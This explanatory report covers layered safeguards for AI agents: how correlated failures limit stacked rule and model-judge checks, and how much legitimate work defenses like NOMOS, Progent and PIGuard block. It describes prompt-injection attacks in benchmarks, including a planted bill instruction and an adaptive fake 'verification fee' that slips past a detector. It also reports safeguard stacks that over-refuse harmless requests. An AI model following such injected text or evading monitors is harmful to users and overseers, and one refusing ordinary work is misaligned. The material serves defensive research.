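Labels also get stricter as an agent combines data, so useful work sometimes requires loosening them, which security researchers call declassification. "We have 4,000 customers" may be harmless, but the number inherits the customer table's label, which lets only Ana and Ben read it. The company needs a rule for releasing such results, such as one that allows totals but not individual records. The approved upload text in Singh and Srinivasa's later experiments works as a very narrow release rule, since it permits one fixed message to one destination.

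An attacker will try to trigger the release, so Microsoft's sample policy lets the agent share data more widely without approval only when nothing untrusted has influenced the agent. Once the office agent has read the supplier's proposal, Ana has to approve any message to someone who lacks access to the agent's sources. An agent that reads outside email all day would almost always be under this restriction, so the number of approval prompts would depend on how often it wrote to such people.

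These prompts can give Ana more information than a bare tool call, because the software tracks which data the agent is trying to share and who would gain access to it. But the sample policy's warning identifies the new readers only by user ID. A developer would have to replace the IDs with names before Ana could recognize that the message was about to reach Dev.

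## Do stacked layers fail independently?

Every check described so far misses some harmful actions, so companies stack several and rely on one to catch what another misses. The usual argument for this is multiplication. Suppose a rule layer misses 13.4% of harmful calls and a model judge misses 10.5%. If their errors are independent, the judge also misses 10.5% of the calls that got past the rules. The joint miss rate, meaning the share of harmful calls that both layers miss, is then

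$$0.134 \times 0.105 \approx 0.014.$$

If layers failed independently, two mediocre ones would have a joint miss rate of only 1.4%, and a third with a 10% miss rate would cut that to 0.14%. But if the rules miss every call that the judge misses, the joint miss rate is 10.5%, the same as the judge's alone.

### Shared difficulty and shared design

Reliability engineers dealt with this problem in the 1980s, when some proposed having separate teams write several versions of a critical program and running them side by side. They hoped that separate teams would make separate mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even complete separation doesn't guarantee this, because some inputs are hard for everyone. If $\theta(x)$ is the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input $x$, the chance that two versions fail together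 is

$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the answer from multiplication. The second measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, so multiplication is correct only in that case.

Suppose 10% of harmful calls are hard to recognize, and two judges each miss 80% of those and 2% of the rest. Each judge misses 9.8% overall, so multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of about 1%. But 64% of the hard calls get past both judges, so the actual joint miss rate is about 6.4%, even though the judges' errors on any particular call are independent.

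Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods, A and B. The chance of a joint failure becomes

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. If the second layer in the example were a set of rules instead of a judge, with the same miss rates but a different 10% of hard calls, the joint miss rate would fall to 0.35%, which is lower than it would be if the two layers failed independently.

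Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) argue in *Modelling software design diversity* that nobody should assume that versions of a program fail independently without measuring it. They describe an experiment at two American universities that produced 27 versions of one program. In a million tests, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. These correlated failures reduced the benefit of redundancy, but groups of three versions that voted on each answer were still, on average, about ten times more reliable than single versions.

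Layers can also fail together because they share a component. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue whose two checking procedures imported the same table of status codes. When the table was wrong, both procedures were wrong, and no input could make them disagree. The same could happen to a validator and a gateway that read the same list of public chat channels. If someone creates a public channel and forgets to add it to the list, both checks will treat it as private.

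### Rules and model judges on the same actions

In October, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested the multiplication argument on 1,119 labeled agent actions, 560 of which a gate should block. One layer was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The other four were model judges: GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each layer received the proposed action and returned allow, warn, block or review (send the action to a person).

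Here are two of the pairs, counting "review" as a catch:

| Pair | Missed by each layer | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 75 and 59 of 560 | 7.9 | 7 |
| Haiku and Opus | 59 and 59 of 560 | 6.2 | 29 |

For the rules and Opus, multiplying their individual miss rates gave roughly the share of harmful actions that both missed. But 5.2% of the harmful actions got past both of the two judges, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if they failed independently.

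Yang turns such results into an equivalent number of independent layers. If $P$ is the joint miss rate and $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, this number is the $n$ for which $g^n = P$:

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}.$$

For two layers, $g$ is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The two pairs give

$$n_{\text{rules, Opus}} = \frac{\ln(7/560)}{\ln(\sqrt{75 \times 59}/560)} = \frac{-4.38}{-2.13} \approx 2.06,$$

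$$n_{\text{Haiku, Opus}} = \frac{\ln(29/560)}{\ln(59/560)} = \frac{-2.96}{-2.25} \approx 1.32.$$

Two layers with independent errors would score exactly 2. The rules and Opus score slightly more because they had 7 joint misses instead of the expected 7.9, a difference that chance could easily produce. Haiku and Opus together are worth only about 1.3 independent layers.

The lowest possible score is 1 when both layers have the same miss rate, and higher when one is much more accurate than the other. For the rules and Opus, the lowest possible score is 1.06, so their actual score of 2.06 is far from complete overlap.

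The other combinations follow the same pattern:

| Stack | $n$, counting "review" as a catch | $n$, counting "review" as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| All four judges | 1.79 | 1.65 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2.25 | 2.77 |

The last row is based on only two joint misses, so its values are very uncertain. If "review" counts as a miss, the rules and Opus jointly missed 7 harmful actions, while all four judges jointly missed 19.

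Errors were also more strongly correlated between two judges than between the rules and a judge. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means that two layers miss exactly the same actions, the median was 0.43 for pairs of judges and 0.01 for the rules with a judge, again counting "review" as a miss.

Using a second judge from another company didn't help much. Yang ran a DeepSeek model on two of the three collections of actions. Its pairs with the other judges scored between 1.26 and 1.43, while pairing it with the rules scored about 1.8.

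### What an extra layer catches

A buyer might expect the more accurate of two candidate layers to add more protection. Yang's results show why this can be wrong. With "review" counted as a miss, the three Claude judges together missed 32 harmful actions. The table shows how many of those each additional layer caught:

| Layer added to the three Claude judges | Miss rate alone | Caught of the 32 |
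|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 13 |
| Rules | 13.9% | 28 |
| Rules plus extra patterns for cloud services | 11.1% | 28 |
| A separate list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 |

The rules were less accurate than GPT-5.5 but caught more than twice as many of the remaining actions. The extra cloud patterns cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth when the rules were tested alone, but did not improve the stack, because each additional action they caught had already been caught by at least one of the three Claude judges.

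An extra layer that makes different errors from the existing ones still adds little if it misses most harmful actions. The list of 50 patterns missed most harmful actions, so it caught only two that the Claude judges had missed.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) draws a similar distinction for groups of programs that vote. A group of strong programs can be very reliable even if they all fail on the same problems, but then voting adds little. Similarly, a high $n$ doesn't mean that a stack lets few harmful actions through, so $n$ has to be read alongside the joint miss rate.

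### When a layer asks for review

GPT-5.5 returned "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more than any other layer. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. Yang lists five conclusions that change with this choice, and all five shift in GPT-5.5's favor when "review" counts as a catch.

The value of adding GPT-5.5 to the Claude judges depended partly on whether "review" counted as a catch. When it did, the Claude judges missed 26 actions, of which GPT-5.5 caught 21 and the rules caught 22. But GPT-5.5 blocked only 13 of its 21 and sent the other eight to a person for review. The apparent advantage of using judges from different companies also halved when "review" counted as a miss.

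How to count "review" depends on how a company handles the requests. If nobody reads them and the action runs anyway, "review" is a miss. If a person reads each one, the result depends on how many harmful actions that person stops. At the 13.6% catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's study, GPT-5.5's effective miss rate would be about 8.7%, close to the pessimistic figure. Yang's test had no human reviewers, and Yang reports both counts.

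### Why judges miss the same actions

The judges might share a weakness, such as trouble with encoded commands. Yang tested this by marking actions that hide a command through encoding or indirect wording. After adjusting for difficulty, these actions were less likely than others to fool two judges at once. But few joint misses involved these actions, so the test can rule out only a strong effect.

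Shared difficulty explains an estimated 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on which other layers' errors Yang used to measure difficulty and on how "review" was counted. The rest could come from similar training or from difficulty that the measure didn't capture. Changing a prompt or a vendor may help a company's judges fail more independently if they share a weakness, but not if the actions are hard for any judge.

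### How well the result holds up

Yang, the paper's only author, also developed AgentTrust, the software that supplied the rules and the three collections of actions. The judges' verdicts, the rules' verdicts and the analysis code are public, so others can check the calculations. But they can't rerun the whole test from the public files, because Yang shares the prompts and some of the actions only on request.

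Two of the collections also gave the rules an advantage. The rules were tuned on the first. For the second, whenever an action exposed a gap, the project team added a rule and kept the action in the collection. The rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of these two collections, but 52.9% in the third, which covers subjects they don't target, such as cloud credentials.

Combining the collections probably makes the rules and judges look more independent than they are. The rules made 46 of their 75 misses in the third collection, where the Claude judges missed fewer actions than usual, going by the published figures. Within the second collection, the largest, the rules paired with a judge scored 1.66 to 1.82, while two judges together scored 1.24 to 1.46. The pairings with rules still did better, but the uncertainty ranges mostly overlap. Removing the rules the team had added for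 this collection barely changed the scores.

The practical benefit of using rules varied even more. In the second collection, Yang made 12 comparisons between stacks with rules and stacks of two judges. When "review" counted as a miss, the stacks with rules did better in all 12. In the third collection, they did better in only one.

The data also can't establish that rules and judges fail independently. If "review" counts as a catch, the odds that GPT-5.5 misses an action could be anywhere from a third as high to ten times as high when the rules miss it as when they catch it. Yang concludes only that the test detected no association.

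A further test used 558 risky pieces of code from another research team. With "review" counted as a miss, the rules missed 431 and the Claude judges missed between 336 and 407. On a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (independence), the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, and pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. Rules again added more independence than a second judge did, but much less than in the main test.

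The difference between rules and judges remained when the models changed. Yang reran the Claude judges with fixed versions, some of them older. When "review" counted as a catch, Sonnet's misses fell from 95 to 21, but its false alarms rose from 4 to 76 of 379 harmless actions. When "review" counted as a miss, pairs of judges still scored 1.20 to 1.37, and rules with a judge scored 1.88 to 2.18. A judge's accuracy can therefore change a lot between versions while the overlap between judges stays about the same.

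### When the attacker adapts

Yang's test used actions fixed in advance. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them and then look for wording that also fools the judge. Adaptive attackers have defeated published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used adaptive attacks, though on harmful chat requests instead of tool calls. In August, they tested seven safeguards on two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. The safeguards included text filters, a guard model, two detectors that read the main model's internal activity, and a system prompt that encourages refusal. An automated attack tried to get 100 harmful requests past each safeguard, adjusting its prompts to that safeguard.

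On Vicuna, the attacks tended to succeed on the same requests whichever safeguard they faced. The correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding the guard model, which blocked almost everything. These correlations aren't enough to show that the safeguards share weaknesses, because when the researchers ran the same attack several times against the model with no safeguard, the runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.03, which is well within the measurement error.

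Most of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get Vicuna to answer than others. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the safeguards don't fail independently, but that their experiment can't show that this is due to how the safeguards work. The attack succeeded too rarely on Llama-2 for a useful comparison.

The researchers also point out that attacking each safeguard separately can make two safeguards fail on the same request even if no single prompt defeats both. The prompt that gets past a text filter may not be the one that gets past a guard model. When the researchers gave all seven safeguards the same prompts, two had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked anything. A correlation can therefore reflect safeguards that do nothing, so the researchers recommend including an unprotected model in the comparison.

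Attacking the assembled stack gave worse results than the separate tests predicted. The following figures are for Vicuna:

| Measure | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% |
| Best of the six safeguards other than the guard model | 65% |
| Those six together, predicted from separate tests | 47% |
| Those six together, attacked as a stack | 57% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven together | 2% |

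Stacking the six weaker safeguards helped, but by less than half as much as the separate tests suggested. None of the four pairs the researchers attacked did better than its stronger member alone. The full stack also refused 83% of harmless requests, although the safeguards, tested one at a time, had refused only 60% between them.

The guard model supplied nearly all the protection, but its effectiveness depended on the attack. A second attack, which used a language model to rewrite its prompts, got past the guard 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first. A stack that depends on one strong layer can lose much of its protection when the attacker changes methods.

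### Mixing kinds of layer

This evidence, mainly from Yang's test, favors adding rules before a second model judge when a company already has one judge and the rules cover the actions its agents take. The older reliability models explain why a different method can help, but they can't predict how much a particular set of rules will add. If the rules miss half of the harmful actions, a second judge may be just as useful.

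Yang compared only two kinds of layer, pattern-matching rules and general chat models. Schema checks, trained injection detectors and information-flow labels might overlap more or less with a judge, but nobody has measured them this way. When Deep and colleagues removed the text search from their full stack, some fragments leaked, which is a small hint that exact checks complement model-based ones.

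Layers may also miss the same failures because they receive the same information. All five of Yang's layers received only the proposed action, so none could have distinguished the two identical posts of Ines Moreau's phone number, one harmless and one a leak. Choosing layers that use different evidence, such as labels recording where data came from, may therefore matter as much as choosing different mechanisms, although Yang's test can't show this.

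A company can measure the overlap directly by running every layer on the same harmful test actions and recording which ones each layer misses. The test needs to be large, because good layers rarely all miss the same action. Yang's full stack missed two of 560 harmful actions, and even a test of that size is compatible with a true joint miss rate anywhere from about 0.04% to 1.3%. Testers should then attack the assembled stack, because a fixed set of actions can't show what an attacker would find by trying to get past all the layers at once.

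## How much useful work do the layers cost?

Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack stopped nearly every attack but also refused most harmless requests. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without clean utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking.

### AgentDojo's tasks and attacks

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, measures both. Its 97 tasks take place in four simulated settings: an office (with email, files and a calendar), a Slack workspace, a travel service and a bank. The agent has 11 to 28 tools, depending on the setting, and its calls change the simulated data.

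In the attack runs, the benchmark plants an instruction in material the agent has to read. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the bill contains a message, supposedly from the user, telling the agent to send money to another account first. The benchmark checks separately whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal and whether it finished the user's task.

In November, Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, recalculated the results of AgentDojo's built-in defenses from its published logs. Every row below covers the same 76 tasks, the same fixed attack and the same model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o:

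| Defense | What it does | Attack success | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off tool results so the model can tell them from instructions | 40.2% | 69.7% |
| Repeated prompt | Repeats the user's request to the model | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| Injection classifier | Looks for injected instructions | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Tool filter | Has a model choose the tools the task needs before the agent starts | 6.5% | 69.7% |

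The classifier and the tool filter stopped about the same share of attacks, but with the classifier the agent completed over a third fewer tasks. With the tool filter, it completed about as many tasks as with no defense (two more out of 76). The tool filter works when an attack needs a tool that the user's task doesn't. If the task is to pay a bill, the agent must keep the payment tool, so an injected instruction can also trigger a payment.

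These runs used a 2024 model, and newer models are harder to hijack. Shavit also ran GPT-5.2 without any defense on ten of the tasks, with two attacks each. The agent read the injected text in all 20 runs and never followed it. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a true rate as high as 14%, but that is far below 45.7%.

### Stricter checks and interrupted tasks

Shavit, who works for the security company Silverfort, also tested a stricter variant of the tool filter. A model reads the user's request and writes a plan that lists the tools the task needs, any argument values the request determines (such as a named recipient), and sometimes an order for the steps. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the plan.

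Shavit replayed the old GPT-4o logs and recorded which calls these checks would have blocked or flagged for review. No agent ran with the checks in place, so the results can't be compared directly with the full runs above. A live agent might have found a way around a block, which could have made the results better or worse.

| What the code checks | Attack success | Harmless tasks interrupted | Harmless tasks interrupted, lookups exempt |
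|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 8.8% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 25.4% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.6% |

Exempting lookups of the user's own data from the checks reduced interruptions without letting through additional harmful actions. An injected search of the user's email does no damage until the agent sends or changes something, and the code still checks that step. Fetching a web page, however, can leak data through the address. When Shavit exempted web fetches too, attack success under the strictest checks rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

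Shavit's preferred version checks tools and arguments and exempts lookups. The paper reports that it blocks 8.8% of harmless tasks outright. That figure leaves out calls that were only flagged for review, but the 4.3% attack success rate counts those calls as stopped. If flagged calls count as stopped in both measures, the share of harmless tasks interrupted rises to 25.4%. A model judge that reviewed the flagged calls cleared a quarter of the harmless ones and none of the harmful ones, which would still leave about a fifth of harmless tasks interrupted.

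### NOMOS and the bank

A plan based on the user's request has to be written again for every task. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe software that compiles a company's written policy into a fixed set of rules for a tool-call gateway. It works in four steps:

1. Code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules, choosing conditions from a fixed list. It repeats this five times.
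3. Code checks each candidate against the tools' schemas, repairs or rejects those that can't work, and keeps the rules that most of the five attempts produced.
4. Code writes the surviving rules to a file, which the gateway applies without calling a model.

The third step prevents a lot of lost work. A shop's policy required the agent to authenticate each customer first, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have done anything. Defects made 37% of the candidate rules from an airline's policy unworkable, and 13% of those from the shop's.

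A workable rule can still be wrong. A telecom policy said to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but NOMOS turned this into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues catch such mistakes by replaying logs of an unprotected agent. In runs where that agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

For AgentDojo's bank, NOMOS produced three rules. Payments may go only to recipients whom the user named or who appear in the transaction history. A new password must come from the user, and the agent may not make changes that nobody requested. In October, Yu and colleagues compared these rules with AgentDojo's own defenses, using the open model gemma-4-26B on the 16 banking tasks:

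| Defense | Attack success | Clean utility | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Spotlighting | 36.5% | 77.1% | 66.0% |
| Repeated prompt | 31.9% | 83.3% | 66.0% |
| Tool filter | 11.8% | 58.3% | 49.7% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

NOMOS's 8.3-point loss comes from four of 48 runs, few enough that chance could explain it. The gateway refused only three calls in the harmless runs. Two were legitimate payments to an account that appeared only in the bill, and the third was a refund the agent had misdirected.

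The tool filter lowered the score by 20.8 points here but did not lower it in the GPT-4o runs. Yu and colleagues explain that the filter removed tools the tasks needed. Both the model and the mix of tasks had changed, so either could account for the difference.

In the same study, with the same model and tasks, Progent allowed 5.6% of attacks and completed 62.5% of tasks when there was no attack. Progent writes its rules from each user's request. Most of the successful attacks came when the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. A rule written from that request can't specify the right recipient, so the attacker's account number got through.

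NOMOS's count of zero successful attacks excludes some payments that the attacks prompted. In eight of the 288 attack runs, the agent responded to the injected instruction by paying someone already in the transaction history. The rules allow such payments, and the benchmark doesn't count them as successful attacks because the money didn't go to the attacker. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, they occurred in 11 of 140 runs and totaled $41,250. Yu and colleagues, who work for the company Corners, also wrote the bank's policy and have not released NOMOS's code.

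### The cost outside the bank

The bank was one of the settings where clean utility fell least. It fell by 5.0 points in the travel service, 22.5 in the office and 76.2 in the Slack workspace, where it went from 90.5% to 14.3%. The average loss across all four settings, weighted by the number of tasks, was about 28 points. Attack success was between 0% and 3.6%.

The main reason is that NOMOS's rules usually require the user to have named the target of an action. That suits a payment to a known supplier. But Slack users ask for things like a summary of the article Bob posted, and the agent has to read messages to find the link. An attacker's link also comes from a message, so the rule can't distinguish the two.

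Gateways can also appear to increase useful work. On a separate test of airline customer service, NOMOS's rules raised Llama-3.3-70B's success rate from 22.8% to 46.8% (117 of 250 runs). With the rules, the agent made only 28 changes to the airline's data across all 250 runs, so at least 89 of the passes involved no change. In those passes the right outcome was to leave the data alone, and a gateway that refuses many calls makes that outcome more likely. The gain shows that the rules prevented mistakes, but it is little evidence of how well the agent completes bookings.

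### Attacks that adapt

AgentDojo's standard attack always uses the same wording, which a detector can learn to recognize. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), first published in June, replaces it with an attacker that learns from its results. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each injection over six rounds. The attacker received only the success rate of each version, with no information about which defense it faced.

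In the bill-payment task, the injection detector PIGuard removed the standard attack's message to the agent. The adaptive attack instead added a small "account verification fee" to the bill and said that the payee's account had changed. PIGuard found no instruction to remove, and the agent paid the attacker.

The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on 57 AgentDojo tasks, excluding those in the office setting, and on 60 tasks from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark covering GitHub, shopping and everyday errands. DataFilter is a model that deletes injected instructions from tool results. DRIFT plans the agent's steps from the user's request, and ROPE blocks a tool call if a sensitive argument came from an untrusted source.

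| Defense | AgentDojo, fixed attack | AgentDojo, adaptive attack | AgentDojo, clean utility | AgentDyn, adaptive attack | AgentDyn, clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% | 59.1% | 46.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% | 14.8% | 25.0% |
| Protect AI's detector | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% | 19.1% | 1.7% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% | 36.6% | 41.7% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% | 12.7% | 6.7% |
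| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% | 7.7% | 18.3% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% | 2.9% | 43.3% |

The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues required it to produce new wording. A real attacker could use whichever worked better.

Adaptive attacks weakened the text filters most. Defenses that restrict actions held up better, because rewording an injection doesn't change which account the attacker wants the agent to pay. ROPE has the best combination of results across the two benchmarks, though several of the researchers behind *AutoDojo* also developed ROPE.

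With newer models, a filter can block far more useful work than it protects. Without any defense, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed only 1.8% of the adaptive injections. Adding PIGuard reduced that to 0.8%, but clean utility fell from 70.2% to 47.4%. For GPT-5.4-mini, PIGuard reduced attack success from 8.7% to 5.1% and clean utility from 77.2% to 47.4%. The models had become better at resisting injection, but the filter still removed harmless text that the agent needed.

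### Progent's fall on new tasks

Progent lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 3.5 points on AgentDojo and by 40 points on AgentDyn. With Progent, GPT-4o-mini completed four of AgentDyn's 60 tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed one. The low AgentDyn results could be due to the particular policies used or to Progent's general approach of restricting tool calls.

Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o write Progent's policies on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and the policies were usable on AgentDojo. AgentDyn's tasks are more open-ended, so it is probably harder to tell from the request which tools the agent will need. DRIFT also plans from the request, and it cut the agent's clean utility on AgentDyn by more than half.

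ROPE also restricts tool calls, but it lost only 3.4 points with GPT-4o-mini and 11.7 with Gemini, so restricting calls doesn't have to ruin an agent's performance on these tasks. Progent's losses more likely come from trying to work out permissions from the request, perhaps made worse by using an old model to write the policies. Running Progent on AgentDyn with carefully handwritten policies would help settle this, but Ma and colleagues report no such test.

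CaMeL depends even more on policies written for the setting, so Ma and colleagues left it out of their AgentDyn runs. They report that the benchmark's developers had tested it and found, with every model they tried, that no attacks succeeded but the agent also completed no tasks, even when it wasn't under attack.

### What several layers cost together

Small false alarm rates add up over a long task. If a check wrongly stops a share $f$ of harmless calls, and a task needs $n$ calls, the chance of at least one interruption is

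$$1-(1-f)^n,$$

assuming the errors are independent. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a 20-call task has an 18% chance of an interruption. Three such checks that err independently raise it to 45%. Even at the 0.4% that Anthropic measured for auto mode, one check would interrupt about 8% of 20-call tasks, although the agent can often recover.

In September, Bhowmik (2026) measured a cheaper stack in *The Price of Safety*, one that protects an agent's long-term memory from false information an attacker might plant. One layer searches for suspicious phrases and another checks where a message came from. A model screens each message before the agent stores anything from it, and the same model later judges each memory the agent retrieves. Bhowmik ran the stack on ordinary conversations with no attacks, then asked the agent 255 questions about them.

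All four layers together used 4.5% more tokens than the unprotected agent and caused no detectable loss of accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a point or two. It was also an easy test of combining layers, because the phrase search never found anything and the origin check had no origin data. Only the two model-based layers blocked anything, and their combined extra token use was the sum of what each added separately.

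Accuracy also understated the damage. When used alone, the model that judged retrieved memories withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. A reviewer examined 50 of those decisions and found a good reason for only two. Of the other 48, 26 removed a relevant memory. Only three of those 26 removals turned a correct answer into a wrong one, probably because other memories contained enough information. A tool-using agent may have no such backup if a gateway refuses a payment its task requires.

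An earlier version of Bhowmik's study attributed a 4.4-point loss of accuracy to this memory check, but about two-thirds of the loss came from running the protected and unprotected agents on different models.

### Waiting for a decision

Rules add almost no delay. Microsoft gives a figure of under 0.1 milliseconds for its toolkit to evaluate a policy, and says this is the full overhead for a single agent running in one process. Messages between agents on different machines take longer, because the software has to verify signatures and send data over the network:

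| Check | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's toolkit, one policy evaluation | Under 0.1 milliseconds |
| Microsoft's toolkit, one message between agents | 5 to 50 milliseconds |
| NOMOS, one call | About 0.003 milliseconds |
| Shavit's model judge, one flagged call | 3.6 seconds (median) |

Even a 50-millisecond delay from a safety layer is hard to notice in an office agent that spends several seconds on each model response, but it can be too long for a robot, whose control loop typically has to respond within 10 milliseconds.

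A model judge adds at least one model call for each action it reviews, so the delay grows with the number of reviews. For a task with 20 tool calls, Microsoft's rules would add at most 2 milliseconds in total. Shavit's judge would add 72 seconds if it reviewed every call, but it reviewed about a quarter of harmless calls, which would add about 19 seconds.

Yu and colleagues built a judge that reads the full dialogue before each change to the airline's data, and compared it with NOMOS's rules. A whole conversation took an average of 37.1 seconds with the judge and 21.3 seconds with the rules, with no significant difference in task success.

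None of these studies measured how long human approval takes. If someone answers a prompt in 30 seconds, the agent waits as long as it would for 300,000 of Microsoft's policy evaluations. Someone in a meeting may not answer for an hour, and a time-sensitive task can fail even if they eventually approve the call.

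## Which layers does a given deployment need?

Every layer adds delay, expense or refused work, so a company should install only the ones that address risks its own agents face. As a shortcut, vendors offer coverage tables that list standard risks and tick the ones their product covers.

### OWASP's ten risks for agents

The usual list of risks is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP published in December 2025. It adds to OWASP's earlier list for applications built on language models by covering applications that take actions. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and technology suppliers contributed to the new list, and its reviewers included people from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute.

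The definitions below condense those given in *Agentic Security* by Sotiropoulos (2026), a co-lead of the project. The last column lists the names used in Microsoft's comparison of its toolkit with other products.

| | OWASP's name | Meaning | Microsoft's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Hostile text changes what the agent is trying to do | Agent goal hijacking |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Excessive capabilities |
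| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent gains access through inherited or leaked credentials | Identity and privilege abuse |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The agent loads a poisoned or fake tool, model or server | Uncontrolled code execution |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Insecure output handling |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Planted falsehoods steer the agent's later behavior | Memory poisoning |
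| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | Unsafe inter-agent communication |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents | Cascading failures |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because the agent is convincing | Human-agent trust deficit |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Rogue agents |

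*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents its list as a response to real incidents and names a case for six of the ten risks. It names none for forged messages between agents or for cascading failures. The security vendor Cycode's own *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* therefore overstates the evidence when it describes the list as built from real incidents, "not projections".

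### Microsoft's ten out of ten

Microsoft credits its own toolkit with covering all ten risks, NeMo Guardrails with about two, Guardrails AI and Portkey with about one each, and LiteLLM with about zero. Microsoft did the scoring itself, using the other products' documentation. It says a product covers a risk only if it deals with the root cause, but in a footnote it defines its own toolkit's 10 out of 10 as meaning that "mitigation components exist" for each risk.

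That is a much weaker standard. The same footnote lists indirect prompt injection, a common way to hijack an agent's goal, among the toolkit's gaps, so giving the toolkit a tick for ASI01 seems to break the stated rule. Microsoft also seems to apply the rule unevenly. NeMo Guardrails gets about two, apparently for one full mark and one partial mark, while LiteLLM gets about zero despite three partial marks.

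Several of the risk names in Microsoft's table don't match OWASP's. Code execution is fourth instead of fifth, and supply chain risks are missing. "Insecure output handling" resembles an item on OWASP's older list for language model applications. Microsoft's change to ASI09 nearly reverses its meaning, since OWASP's concern is that people trust agents too much. Microsoft's control for that row is an audit trail, which would help if people trusted agents too little but wouldn't stop an employee who had been convinced by an agent from approving a fraudulent payment.

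Microsoft uses OWASP's names elsewhere, for example in *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, so the comparison may be out of date. Correcting the names would lower other products' scores too. NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI get their clearest credit for output handling, which isn't one of OWASP's ten agentic risks.

Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)*, a second self-assessment of the same toolkit, reports lower coverage. It rates coverage of eight of 11 risks "full" and three "partial": supply chain, memory poisoning and human trust. One of the eight, untraceable agents, isn't on OWASP's published list, so the toolkit is rated "full" on seven of OWASP's ten risks.

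The two assessments contradict each other on whether the toolkit provides memory integrity checks. The comparison says it does, while the second assessment says it doesn't yet provide them in the application layer. They may describe different versions of the software.

Some of the "full" ratings also rest on controls that address only part of the risk:

| Risk | Control behind the "full" rating | What the control leaves open |
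|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Patterns that block known phrases in incoming messages | Paraphrased instructions |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Removal of personal data from messages | An agent that uses another agent's leaked token |
| Unexpected code execution | Checks on the developer's source code | Code the agent writes after release |

A component can also be present but not work. Microsoft traces two incidents to placeholder trust checks that approved everything, and a table that counts components would have counted those checks.

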